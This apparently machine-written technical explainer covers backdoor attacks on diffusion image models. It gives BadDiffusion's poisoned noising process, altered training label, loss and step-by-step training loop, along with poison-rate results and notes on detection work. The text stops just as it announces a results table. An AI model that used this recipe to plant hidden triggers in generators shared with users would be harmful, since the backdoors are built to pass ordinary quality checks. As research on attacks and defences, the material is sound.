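# Backdoor attacks on diffusion models and how training objectives shape them

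## What a diffusion model learns and what a backdoor is

A diffusion model generates images (or sound, or video) by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. If a diffusion model has a backdoor in its noise input, it still turns ordinary noise into ordinary images, but noise containing the trigger makes it produce the backdoor target, an output the attacker chose in advance. The idea comes from image classifiers, and adapting it to diffusion models took some work because the two kinds of model learn from their training images in different ways.

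### Adding noise

The standard formulation is the denoising diffusion probabilistic model, or DDPM, which Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, developed into a high-quality image generator. It has two halves. The forward process is a fixed rule, with nothing to learn, that adds noise to a training image x_0 over steps t = 1 to T. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

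q(x_t | x_{t−1}) = N(√(1−β_t) x_{t−1}, β_t I)

N(m, vI) is a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v, independent for each pixel. β_t sets how much noise step t adds. Ho and colleagues scaled pixel values to the range −1 to 1, used T = 1,000 steps, and increased β_t linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02.

Nobody has to run the steps one at a time. Write α_t = 1 − β_t, so that x_t equals √α_t x_{t−1} plus noise of variance 1 − α_t. Substituting the same expression for x_{t−1} gives √(α_t α_{t−1}) x_{t−2} plus two independent noises, whose variances α_t(1 − α_{t−1}) and 1 − α_t add up to 1 − α_t α_{t−1}. The pattern repeats all the way down to x_0. With ᾱ_t for the product α_1 α_2 … α_t, the result is

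x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε, where ε ~ N(0, I)

Every noised image is therefore a weighted sum of the original image and a single draw of noise. As t grows, ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0. At the last step of the schedule above, √ᾱ_T is about 0.006, so x_T contains almost nothing of the original image and is very close to a draw from N(0, I). This is why generation can begin from such a draw, which is called the initial noise.

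A single pixel makes this concrete. Take a step where √ᾱ_t = 0.5 and √(1−ᾱ_t) = 0.866, which the schedule reaches a little before step 370. Let the pixel be white, x_0 = 1, and let the noise drawn for it be ε = 0.2. Then

x_t = 0.5 × 1 + 0.866 × 0.2 = 0.673

### Predicting the noise

The second half of the model, the reverse process, runs from noise back to image, and this is the part with a neural network in it. The network, written ε_θ, receives the noised image x_t and the step number t and outputs an estimate of the noise ε. Its training objective is the noise-prediction loss:

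L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε, t)‖²

E is the average over training images, steps and noise draws. The training program randomly picks an image and a step between 1 and T, draws fresh noise, and mixes the image and noise using the closed form. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error, and repeats the process. For the example pixel, the network receives 0.673 and the correct output is 0.2, so an output of 0.3 would give a squared error of 0.01.

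Ho and colleagues derived this loss by simplifying a bound on the likelihood of the training data. The bound compares two Gaussians at each step: the distribution of x_{t−1} when both x_t and the true image are known, and the network's own distribution for x_{t−1}. With the variances fixed, only the means can differ, and that difference reduces to the noise-prediction error times a weight that depends on t. Dropping the weight improved the images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the Fréchet Inception Distance (a measure of image quality defined below; lower is better) fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

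Given x_t, the noise determines the image, because the closed form rearranges to x_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) ε)/√ᾱ_t. For the pixel, (0.673 − 0.866 × 0.2)/0.5 recovers the original value of 1. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) derives from this that a network which minimises the error in the noise also minimises the error in the predicted clean image. However, the ratio between the two errors changes with t. At the example step, an error of 0.1 in the noise produces an error of 0.17 in the pixel, and near t = T the multiplier is above 150.

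The network usually cannot predict the noise exactly, because different images can lead to the same x_t. The value 0.673 could also have come from a black pixel, x_0 = −1, with a larger noise draw of 1.355. The expected squared error is lowest when the network outputs the average of the possible noise values, weighted by how likely each one is. If half the training images had a white pixel at that spot and half a black one, the white pixel would have a probability of 0.71 given this x_t, and the best output would be 0.71 × 0.2 + 0.29 × 1.355, or about 0.53. So the network learns a property of the whole training set at a given noise level, and the noise drawn for any one example has little effect on what it learns.

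That property has a name in statistics. The score function of a distribution is the gradient of its log density, and it points in the direction in which data become more probable. For one image, the noised version is Gaussian around √ᾱ_t x_0, and differentiating the log of that density gives

∇ log q(x_t | x_0) = −(x_t − √ᾱ_t x_0)/(1−ᾱ_t) = −ε/√(1−ᾱ_t)

which for the example pixel is −0.2/0.866 = −0.231. Averaging over all the images that could have produced x_t turns this into the score of the noised data as a whole. Predicted noise is thus an estimate of the score up to a known factor, −1/√(1−ᾱ_t), and *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) accordingly treats DDPM training as regression on the score in other variables. Networks that predict the clean image or a velocity are further rewritings of the same thing. Noise prediction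 remains common in image models, according to the tutorial review *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), because the loss is simpler.

### Generating an image

To generate, the program draws x_T from N(0, I) and applies the network once per step, from t = T down to 1. Ho and colleagues used this update, known as ancestral sampling:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) (x_t − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z

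The bracketed expression subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, and the factor in front undoes the shrinking from the forward step. The last term adds a little fresh noise z ~ N(0, I), and σ_t² = β_t is one setting that works. The final sampling step omits z.

Because of the fresh noise, ancestral sampling is stochastic, and the same x_T leads to a different image on each run. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found that the same trained network also supports a deterministic sampler, DDIM, in which x_T alone fixes the image. Their update computes the predicted clean image x̂_0 and then noises it again to the next lower level:

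x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}−σ_t²) ε_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t z

One choice of σ_t reproduces ancestral sampling, and σ_t = 0 (written η = 0 in most software) removes the randomness. DDIM also tolerates skipped steps, which made it 10 to 50 times faster in their tests. The general relation between the two kinds of sampler is clearest when the steps become infinitely small. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, wrote the stochastic sampler as a stochastic differential equation (SDE) and the deterministic one as an ordinary differential equation (ODE):

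SDE: dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² s(x, t)] dt + g(t) dw̄

ODE: dx = [f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² s(x, t)] dt

Here s is the score, f and g follow from the noise schedule, and dw̄ is the fresh noise. Both equations use the same network for s, but the ODE gives it half the weight to make up for the missing noise term. If the score is exact, the two produce the same distribution of images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a family of samplers that runs from the ODE to the SDE and beyond. Users can choose any of them after training.

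One large jump with the example pixel shows the difference in weighting. Suppose the network predicts a noise of 0.2 and the sampler moves from √ᾱ = 0.5 to a less noisy level where √ᾱ = 0.6 and √(1−ᾱ) = 0.8. The deterministic update gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.76. The stochastic update gives 0.723 plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.511. Both multiply x_t by 1.2, but the deterministic update then subtracts 0.239 times the network's output, while the stochastic update subtracts 0.423 times that output. The ratio of the two weights is about 0.565, and it gets closer to one half as the jumps get smaller.

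### The classifier backdoor

The standard example of a backdoor predates DDPM. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who pays someone else to train an image classifier, or downloads one, and checks its accuracy on held-out images before accepting it. A dishonest supplier wants the classifier to pass this check but give a wrong answer of the supplier's choosing whenever the trigger is in the picture.

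The attacker copies a random share of the training images, stamps a small patch on the copies, changes their labels to the class the attacker wants, adds them to the training set and trains as usual. The poison rate is the share of training examples used to plant the backdoor. The loss function doesn't need to change, because each stamped copy explicitly pairs a patched input with the attacker's chosen label, and ordinary training fits these pairs along with all the others.

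Gu and colleagues used one bright pixel in the corner of an image as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of making a network mistake one handwritten digit for another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger. They then trained a detector for American traffic signs that misread more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on them. With a yellow square as the sticker, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. The detector also misread a photograph of a real stop sign with a real Post-it note on it. Measuring accuracy on held-out images would not have revealed these backdoors, because those images do not contain the trigger.

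### What the attacker wants from a generator

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) applied the two aims to image generation. It introduced BadDiffusion, an attack that moves the centre of the noising process. TrojDiff, which followed soon after, changes the noise distribution and the sampler. In the BadDiffusion scenario, a user downloads a diffusion model from a public repository and tests the quality of its images. The attacker wants high utility, meaning that the model generates about as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent, and high specificity, meaning that it reliably produces the target when the trigger is present. The target may be one fixed image or any image of a certain class.

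The usual measure of utility is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. An image-recognition network called Inception converts a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones into lists of features. The evaluator computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each set and takes the distance between the two Gaussians they define:

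FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^{1/2})

FID is 0 when the generated and reference images have identical statistics. The score depends on the reference images. The DDPM that scored 3.17 against the CIFAR-10 training set scored 5.24 against the test set. An FID is therefore useful mainly in comparison with a clean model's FID, measured by the same procedure. Like the classifier's accuracy check, FID also misses the backdoor, because the evaluator generates images from ordinary noise without the trigger.

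The measure of specificity depends on the target. When the target is one fixed image, the natural measure is the pixel-by-pixel mean squared error (MSE) between the triggered outputs and that image. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, averages it over 10,000 generated images. In its CIFAR-10 runs at a poison rate of 10%, BadDiffusion reached an MSE of 0.020 with an FID of 18.21, while VillanDiffusion, a later attack, had a worse MSE of 0.030 but a better FID of 13.50, so neither measure can replace the other. Because the MSE is an average, a low value could mean that every output is close to the target, or that most match it exactly and a few miss it altogether.

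The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered generations that count as the target. It suits targets such as "any picture of a cat", which have no single image to compare against, but it requires a judge to decide which pictures count. Lin and colleagues used two judges, a standard image classifier and the multimodal model GPT-4o, which answered yes-or-no questions about each picture. One attack they tested, EvilEdit, used a trigger in the caption that was meant to turn dogs into cats. Its success rate was 37.1% according to the classifier and 61.1% according to GPT-4o. Success rates from papers that use different judges are therefore hard to compare.

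## Why ordinary data poisoning does not plant a trigger in the noise

BadNets attacks a classifier by editing only its training images and their labels. An unconditional diffusion model takes only noise as input, so it has no labels to change. The first papers on diffusion backdoors explain this difficulty in different ways, and their explanations are somewhat imprecise.

*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li) gives two reasons why ordinary data poisoning does not plant a trigger in the noise. The denoising objective "does not explicitly include inputs and outputs", so an attacker cannot specify a triggered input and the output that should follow from it. Adding a trigger to the noise also changes the range of values that the network receives. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) attributes the failure to the fact that a diffusion model learns the score function of the data distribution, not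 the distribution itself.

### Autoencoders and GANs

Older generative models were easier to attack. *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) began with autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The usual loss compares the reconstruction with the original. For some training batches, Salem and colleagues stamped a coloured square on the input and compared the output with a target image instead, so the loss directly trained the model to turn the stamped image into the target. With a single fixed target, the error on stamped test images was almost zero, and the reconstruction error on clean images rose by less than 0.001.

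They then attacked generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator turns a vector of random noise into an image in one pass. It is trained against a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The trigger was a value of −100 in the last position of the noise vector, far outside the range of ordinary noise. They trained a second discriminator to distinguish the generator's outputs on triggered vectors from images in the target distribution. On ordinary noise, the backdoored GAN's FID stayed within about 2% of a clean GAN's.

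Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, used a simpler method. They added a penalty to the generator's loss:

‖G(z_trigger) − x_target‖²

G is the generator, z_trigger is a noise vector the attacker picks, and x_target is the image it should produce. One version of the attack retrained an existing CIFAR-10 generator and reduced the squared distance between G(z_trigger) and x_target to 0.003. The retrained generator had an FID of 51.5, compared with 51.4 for the original.

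All of these attacks require the attacker to control the loss. Rawat and colleagues also considered poisoning a GAN through its data alone, by adding k target images to n real ones. In theory, the generator then produces the target in a share k/(k+n) of its outputs, whatever the noise. In their experiments, the share had to be at least 10% before the generator reproduced the target reasonably well, and at that point the attack was easy to notice and training was unstable.

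Poisoned data alone does not give a GAN a noise trigger either, even though a GAN does not learn a score, so the explanation in *VillanDiffusion* is incomplete. Poisoned data does change the score a diffusion model learns, and this changes what the model generates. The GAN attacks worked because GAN training runs the generator from noise to finished image, which lets the attacker write a loss that links a chosen noise vector to a chosen image.

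### The missing pair

Taken literally, the statement in *TrojDiff* is too strong, because the noise-prediction loss does have an input, the noised image x_t, and a correct output, the noise ε. But unlike a classifier's training set, which stores each image with its label, a diffusion model's training set stores only the clean image x_0. The training program draws t and ε afresh each time it uses an image, so over 50 passes through the training set, one image yields 50 different inputs, each with its own correct output. Someone who can edit only the images controls x_0 but not t or ε.

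A backdoor in the noise needs a training pair that matches a particular initial noise x_T with the final image it should lead to. This procedure never makes such a pair, because the program draws ε independently of x_0. At t = T the input is almost entirely ε, so it contains hardly any information about which image the program mixed in. In the previous section's example, where a pixel was white as often as black, the probability of white given the noised value was 0.71. For the same pixel at t = T, even a noised value of 1 gives a probability of only 0.503.

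An attacker could try to copy the GAN penalty by running the whole sampler during training and comparing its final image with the target. For a 1,000-step model, this would take 1,000 network evaluations per example. The attacker would also have to change the training objective, which goes beyond data poisoning.

With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM at η = 0, each x_T leads to exactly one image, so a trained model does link noise to images. However, these links follow from the score, which depends on the whole training distribution. Adding images to the training set changes that distribution, but it does not let an attacker assign a chosen image to a chosen noise pattern.

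### Adding copies of the target

Suppose an attacker adds copies of a target image y to an unconditional dataset until they make up a share p of it. The best possible network outputs the average of the noise values that could have produced x_t, so its prediction is a weighted sum:

ε*(x_t, t) = w · ε_y + (1 − w) · ε_clean

ε_y is the noise that would have turned y into x_t, and ε_clean is the best prediction for the original dataset. The weight w is the probability that x_t came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

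w = p q(x_t | y) / [p q(x_t | y) + (1 − p) q(x_t | clean)]

where q(x_t | clean) is the density of noised images from the original dataset. Nothing in either formula refers to a trigger. At t = T the two densities are nearly equal, so w is close to p for almost any ordinary draw of noise. As generation proceeds and an image takes shape, w moves towards 0 or 1. Its average over all noised images is exactly p at every step, because a share p of them did come from the target. An accurate sampler therefore ends at the target in a share p of its runs.

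At p = 5%, a user who generates 100 pictures should expect about five copies of the target. The backdoor fails on both of the attacker's aims, since the target appears when nobody has called for it and the attacker has no dependable way to call for it. (An attacker who only wants the target to turn up now and then may settle for a small p.)

Real networks only approximate this result. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) compared how often attributes occurred in the training data and in the output of unconditional models trained on faces and fashion photographs. The frequencies shifted, but less in diffusion models than in BigGAN. This supports the estimate of "about p" for broad attributes. It is weaker evidence for one image repeated thousands of times, which a network might memorise and reproduce at a somewhat different rate.

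The argument also has an exception in principle. The initial noise in training still contains the image at about 0.6% of its strength, which can add up over thousands of pixels. If someone stamps the noise with a pattern that closely resembles the target, w rises, and the exact denoiser could well end at the target. But this requires a trigger that looks like the target. Nothing in the poisoned dataset would make a stop sign in the noise produce a picture of a hat, one of the combinations used with BadDiffusion.

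### Stamping the trigger on training images

Suppose the attacker uses only the other half of the BadNets recipe, the stamp, putting a white square in the corner of a share p of the training images and changing nothing else. The square becomes part of x_0, and the training program adds noise to it as it does to the rest of the image. The correct output is still the noise alone, so the network learns to remove the noise and leave the square in place. The resulting model draws a white square in the corner of about a share p of its images.

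By the last step of the forward process, the square has almost vanished along with the rest of the image, so training at that step gives the network no examples of noise with a clearly visible square. Adding copies of the target to the same dataset would not help, because the stamped images and the copies are separate training examples that the loss never connects. The model would generate some stamped images and some targets.

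In two experiments, marks in the training images also appeared in generated images. *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (2023) hid a 64-bit code in the training images of unconditional and class-conditional models, and a decoder could then read the code in the images they generated. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied the BadNets recipe to models that take a caption or class, without changing the training loss or the sampler. In one test, they stamped 10% of the images in a ten-class dataset and captioned them as garbage trucks. When they then asked the model for a garbage truck, 73.4% of the pictures contained the stamp. Among the training images with that caption, the stamp's share would be about half if the classes were equally large. The share p therefore does not reliably predict how often models like these generate the stamp. The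 stamp still appeared in the output, but it did not become a pattern that someone could put into the initial noise to activate a backdoor.

The result changes when generation starts from a lightly noised picture, because the stamp is then still visible in the network's input. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) exploits this in models that clean up suspicious images before a classifier receives them. One version of the attack poisons only the fine-tuning data.

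### Putting the trigger into a clean model's noise

A trigger in the noise affects a clean model's output but does not make the model produce the attacker's target. In the BadDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues gave an unmodified CIFAR-10 model noise stamped with a grey box or a stop sign and compared the output with five possible targets. The mean squared error was between 0.106 and 0.338. Structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images, was below 0.001 in every case. After BadDiffusion training at a poison rate of 20%, the mean squared error was below 0.001 for every combination of trigger and target.

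The clean model misses because it was trained on only a narrow set of inputs at t = T. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If each value is drawn from N(0, 1), the sum of their squares averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. Adding a white square of 14 × 14 pixels to the noise raises the expected sum by 588, more than seven standard deviations. The network has almost never received such an input, so the loss does not constrain its output there. It may respond to the square by brightening that area of the picture, or it may produce something meaningless.

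Truong and Le (2026) likewise write in *TooBad* that an arbitrary trigger usually makes a clean model produce an image unlike the training data and far from the target. But Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Diff-Cleanse* that clean models also have "natural" triggers, which are patterns in the noise that make the outputs nearly identical. These outputs are mostly meaningless to people, such as plain black images or something close to random noise. The clean CIFAR-10 model's results are consistent with this kind of collapse, because for three of the five targets the error was the same to three digits with either trigger. A clean model can therefore respond strongly to a pattern in its noise without containing anything the attacker chose.

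Adding a trigger directly to the noise also creates a range problem, which *TrojDiff* raises. Chen and colleagues describe the input noise as lying approximately between −1 and 1, the interval to which DDPM scales its images. About a third of draws from N(0, 1) fall outside that interval, so the problem is better understood as one of scale. Adding a white pixel to the noise moves the average input there from 0 to 1, and values near 3 become fairly common. To avoid this, they blend the trigger and the noise, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 respectively in their main experiments. The input at a white pixel then has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6.

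Blending keeps the values small, but the input still differs from ordinary noise. With these weights, the expected sum of squares for a CIFAR-10 input is at most about 1,600, roughly half that of standard Gaussian noise. *DisDet* (2024) found a clear difference between the distribution of noise containing TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger and that of Gaussian noise. An attack can also work without keeping the values small. BadDiffusion adds its trigger to noise at full strength and still succeeds because its training includes such inputs.

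### What the attacker has to change

To plant a trigger in the noise, the attacker has to change how the training program makes x_t or the correct output that goes with it. Truong and Le write the altered noising process in a general form that also covers BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion:

x_t = a(t) y + b(t) ε + c(t) δ

Here y is the target, δ is the trigger, and a, b and c set how much of each goes into the mixture at step t. The mixture starts as nearly all target and ends as noise containing the trigger. Training on these mixtures provides the missing connection between the triggered noise and the target, because the network gets examples at every noise level between them. The correct output must also suit the sampler that will later use the network.

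"Data poisoning" is therefore a misleading name for these attacks. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) uses it for BadDiffusion, but Chou and colleagues wrote in the original paper that their attack must modify the diffusion steps as well as the training data, and Lin and colleagues describe it the same way in their benchmark. Pan and colleagues compared the assumptions behind the early attacks and found that BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion all alter the training objective. This means that someone who can only add images to a public dataset cannot carry out any of the three.

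The argument applies to models whose only input at generation is noise. A model that also takes a caption has the loss

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

where c is the caption. The program still draws the noise independently of the image, but the caption comes from the dataset, where it is stored next to the image, and the user supplies a caption again at generation. An attacker who edits only the dataset can therefore pair a trigger word with a target image, and the ordinary loss will teach the model to connect them.

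## BadDiffusion: moving the centre of the noising process

If a diffusion model takes no captions, its dataset has no caption-image pairs for an attacker to tamper with, so the attacker has to pair a trigger with a target image inside the noising process. BadDiffusion was the first attack to do this. In ordinary training, every image fades into noise centred on zero. For a share of the training examples, BadDiffusion instead makes the target image fade into noise centred on a picture that contains the trigger. A network that learns to reverse both processes turns plain noise into ordinary images and noise with the trigger into the target.

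### The poisoned forward process

Let y be the target and g the trigger, for example a grey box or a pair of eyeglasses. A mask M equals 1 at the pixels the trigger covers and 0 everywhere else. For each poisoned example, the training program takes a clean image x and stamps the trigger on it:

r = M ⊙ g + (1 − M) ⊙ x

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so r has the trigger's values under the mask and the clean image's values outside it. The program then mixes the target, the stamped image and a draw of noise:

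x'_t = √ᾱ_t y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) r + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

In the first steps, √ᾱ_t is close to 1, and x'_t is the target with a little noise. As t grows, the stamped image gradually replaces the target, because their weights always add up to 1. At t = T, only about 0.6% of the target remains, and x'_T is very close to a draw from N(r, I). The noise is as strong as in ordinary training at every step, so only the centre differs. BadDiffusion also reuses the ordinary noise schedule to set the trigger's weight, while TrojDiff uses a separate one, as the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) points out.

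Subtracting r from both sides gives a simpler view of the process:

x'_t − r = √ᾱ_t (y − r) + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

This is the ordinary closed form, applied to the image y − r. The attack therefore shifts the origin, so that noising shrinks the target towards r instead of towards zero, while adding the same noise as before. Each step follows the same pattern. Given x'_{t−1}, x'_t has mean √α_t x'_{t−1} + (1 − √α_t) r and variance β_t.

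The example pixel from the first section shows the shift. Take the same step, where √ᾱ_t = 0.5 and √(1−ᾱ_t) = 0.866, and the same noise, ε = 0.2. Let the pixel be white in the target, y = 1, and dark grey in the stamped image, r = −0.5. Then

x'_t = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.866 × 0.2 = 0.423

Measured from r, the same pixel is at 0.923. The ordinary process would give the same result for an image value of 1.5, since 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.866 × 0.2 = 0.923.

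The paper gives two different weights for r, which matters for anyone reimplementing the attack. Equation 6 uses 1 − √ᾱ_t, as above, but a formula in the text after equation 8 uses √(1−ᾱ_t). For the example pixel, the later formula would change the weight from 0.5 to 0.866 and make x'_t 0.240. The appendix derives the training loss from the version in equation 6, so the later formula looks like a mistake.

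### An output that suits the ordinary sampler

An attacker who also controlled the sampler could keep the network's training label unchanged. At each step, the sampler would give the network x'_t unchanged, subtract r from x'_t before applying the ordinary update, and add r back afterwards. But in the BadDiffusion scenario, the victim downloads only the model and runs it with standard software. The shift therefore has to come from the network's output, so the attacker must change the training label.

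The change of origin shows what the new label must be. In coordinates measured from r, the process is ordinary, so the ordinary ancestral update (without its fresh noise) is the right way to go back one step:

x'_{t−1} − r = (1/√α_t) (x'_t − r − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · ε)

Moving r to the right-hand side gives

x'_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) (x'_t − (1−√α_t) r − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · ε)

The victim's software knows nothing about r and computes

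x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) (x_t − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · output)

The two agree if the output accounts for both of the subtracted terms. Solving for it gives the label for a poisoned example:

output = ε + [√(1−ᾱ_t)(1−√α_t)/(1−α_t)] r

Chou and colleagues reach the same expression by working through the Gaussian distribution of x'_{t−1} given x'_t and the target. The factor in front of r becomes simpler because 1 − α_t equals (1 − √α_t)(1 + √α_t):

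output = ε + [√(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t)] r

In the standard schedule Ho and colleagues used, √α_t is at least 0.989, so 1/(1+√α_t) stays between 0.500 and 0.503. The poisoned label is therefore the true noise plus about 0.5√(1−ᾱ_t) r. The added term grows from about 0.005 r at the first step to about 0.5 r at the last.

At every step, the sampler divides by √α_t to undo the shrinking towards zero in ordinary noising. In the poisoned process the shrinking was towards r, so the division also enlarges r slightly, by about 1% at t = T and less at later stages of generation. The added part of the output removes this excess. In *BadDiffusion*, the slides for their conference talk, Chou, Chen and Ho describe the correction more informally as removing the face and the eyeglasses.

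For the example pixel, the label is 0.2 + 0.434 × (−0.5), which is about −0.017. With that output, the victim's update moves the pixel from 0.4232 to 0.4249 before adding fresh noise. With the uncorrected label of 0.2, the same update would give 0.4231. The difference is only 0.0018, but it recurs at every step in the same direction. If a network perfectly predicted only ε, its samples would deviate from the intended path by about 0.8 r, or −0.4 for this pixel, by the time generation reached √ᾱ_t = 0.5. The network would then be receiving inputs unlike those it trained on.

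The factor of one half depends on the weights in the ancestral update. A deterministic sampler such as DDIM weights the network's output differently, and the backdoor largely fails with such a sampler.

### The loss and the training loop

The complete loss has one part for clean examples and one for poisoned examples:

Clean: ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t x + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε, t)‖²

Poisoned: ‖ε + [√(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t)] r − ε_θ(x'_t, t)‖²

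The attacker first picks a random share p of the dataset as the poisoned set and leaves the rest clean. The training program then repeats these steps until the model converges:

1. Draw an image x from the combined dataset, a step t between 1 and T, and fresh noise ε.
2. If x is in the clean set, noise it in the usual way and use ε as the label.
3. If x is in the poisoned set, stamp the trigger on it to get r, mix r with the target and the noise to get x'_t, and use the altered label.
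4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error.

Each image in the poisoned set supplies only the background behind the trigger. For these images, the model is always trained to generate y.

Adding copies of the target to a dataset fails because, at t = T, a noised copy looks like any other noised image. BadDiffusion removes this ambiguity by centring poisoned examples on a stamped photograph, r, at t = T, while clean examples stay centred on zero. The input is then strong evidence of which process produced it, so the network can learn a separate response to each. Near t = 1 the two tasks hardly conflict, because r has almost no weight and the poisoned label is close to plain ε. The network only has to remove a little noise from a picture of the target there.

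BadDiffusion trains the backdoor on different inputs from the ones that activate it. The poisoned examples contain the trigger on top of a full-strength photograph, but generation starts from N(g, I), which is ordinary noise plus the trigger alone. Outside the mask, g is zero, or mid-grey on the scale from −1 to 1, so the input resembles a poisoned example where the trigger is and a clean example everywhere else. Neither part of the loss directly trains the network on this combination. The attack therefore works only if the network's response to the trigger carries over from photographs to empty backgrounds, which has to be tested experimentally.

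### Results on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model released by Google, updating all its layers for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) on a V100 graphics card. They used two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, each 14 × 14 pixels on a 32 × 32 image. The five targets were a shoe, a hat, a box in the corner, the trigger's own pattern in the same place, and that pattern shifted up and to the left. To measure specificity, they averaged the MSE over 10,000 images generated from noise with the trigger. To measure utility, they compared 10,000 images generated from ordinary noise with the 50,000 training images. Most results are averages over three runs.

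The table gives the lowest and highest values across the five targets, from the paper's appendix. These results come from sampling without clipping intermediate values to the pixel range. Clipping weakens the backdoor.

| Poison rate | FID, grey box | FID, stop sign | MSE, grey box | MSE, stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 14.83 | 14.83 | 0.106–0.338 | 0.106–0.338 |
| 5% | 8.22–9.92 | 8.09–8.83 | 0.051–0.158 | 0.057–0.166 |
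| 10% | 8.41–10.98 | 7.42–7.83 | 0.0026–0.0070 | 0.0036–0.0095 |
| 20% | 8.13–12.86 | 7.68–8.35 | 0.00001–0.00015 | 0.00002–0.00071 |
| 50% | 8.42–20.10 | 7.68–8.14 | at most 0.00002 | at most 0.00002 |
| 90% | 12.25–55.42 | 7.22–7.98 | at most 0.00001 | at most 0.00001 |

The attack clearly works at a 20% poisoning rate, despite the gap between stamped photographs and the bare trigger. Chou and colleagues conclude that 5% is enough in most settings, though in their slides they say 5 to 10% is needed. The appendix figures fit the slides better, since at 5% the errors are still between 30% and 68% of the clean model's.

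An average error of that size could mean that every output is a blurred version of the target, or that some outputs match it and others miss completely. The structural similarity scores suggest the second. Suppose each run either hits the target exactly or misses by as much as the clean model did. With the grey box at 5%, the errors would then imply hits in 34% of runs for the hat and 70% for the shoe. Structural similarity is about 1 for a hit and about 0 for a miss, so its average is a separate estimate of the hit rate, and it gives 31% and 63%. The two estimates are within 11 percentage points of each other for all ten combinations of trigger and target. A backdoor that works a third or two thirds of the time may still be useful to an attacker, but it falls well short of high specificity. At 10% the similarity scores rise to between 0.92 and 0.99. (The benchmark by Lin and colleagues reported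 a larger error at that rate, 0.020.)

Most backdoored models have a better FID than the clean one, more likely because the clean model had room to improve than because poisoning improves ordinary images. The clean model's FID of 14.83 is far worse than the original DDPM's 3.17, and fine-tuning adds 50 epochs of training. A fair comparison needs a clean model given the same extra training on clean data. Chou and colleagues trained one, but they report its FID as about 28.59 and describe that as better than the pre-trained model's. Lower is better, so either the number or the description must be wrong. The experiments do support the narrower claim that matters to an attacker, that a user who compares the downloaded model's FID with the public original's would find nothing to worry about at moderate poison rates.

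### How much training the attack needs

Chou and colleagues also trained backdoored models from scratch for 400 epochs, once per setting, with the grey box as the trigger. They consider fine-tuning more efficient because it gives a lower FID and what they describe as a comparable MSE. With the hat as the target, fine-tuned models had FIDs between 8.53 and 10.25 at poison rates of 5%, 20% and 50%, while models trained from scratch had FIDs between 18.01 and 24.63.

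Fine-tuning and training from scratch produce comparable errors only at the higher poison rates. At 5%, the MSE for the hat was 0.158 after fine-tuning and 0.000003 after training from scratch. For the box in the corner, it was 0.053 and 0.00005. A poison rate of 5% can therefore be enough for a nearly perfect backdoor if training lasts long enough.

This suggests that the total number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. The dataset has 50,000 images, so a rate of 5% gives the network 125,000 poisoned examples over 50 epochs and a million over 400. A rate of 10% for 50 epochs and a rate of 50% for 10 epochs both give 250,000. For the box in the corner, these two settings ended with almost the same MSE, 0.0026 and 0.0029. For the hat, the values differed more, at 0.0070 and 0.0007, so the count is at best a rough guide. Fitting the poisoned examples into fewer epochs also lowers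 image quality. For the box in the corner, the run at 50% had an FID of 40.44, compared with 10.98 for the run at 10%.

Results every ten epochs show how quickly the backdoor forms. The table below is for the grey box trigger and the hat target.

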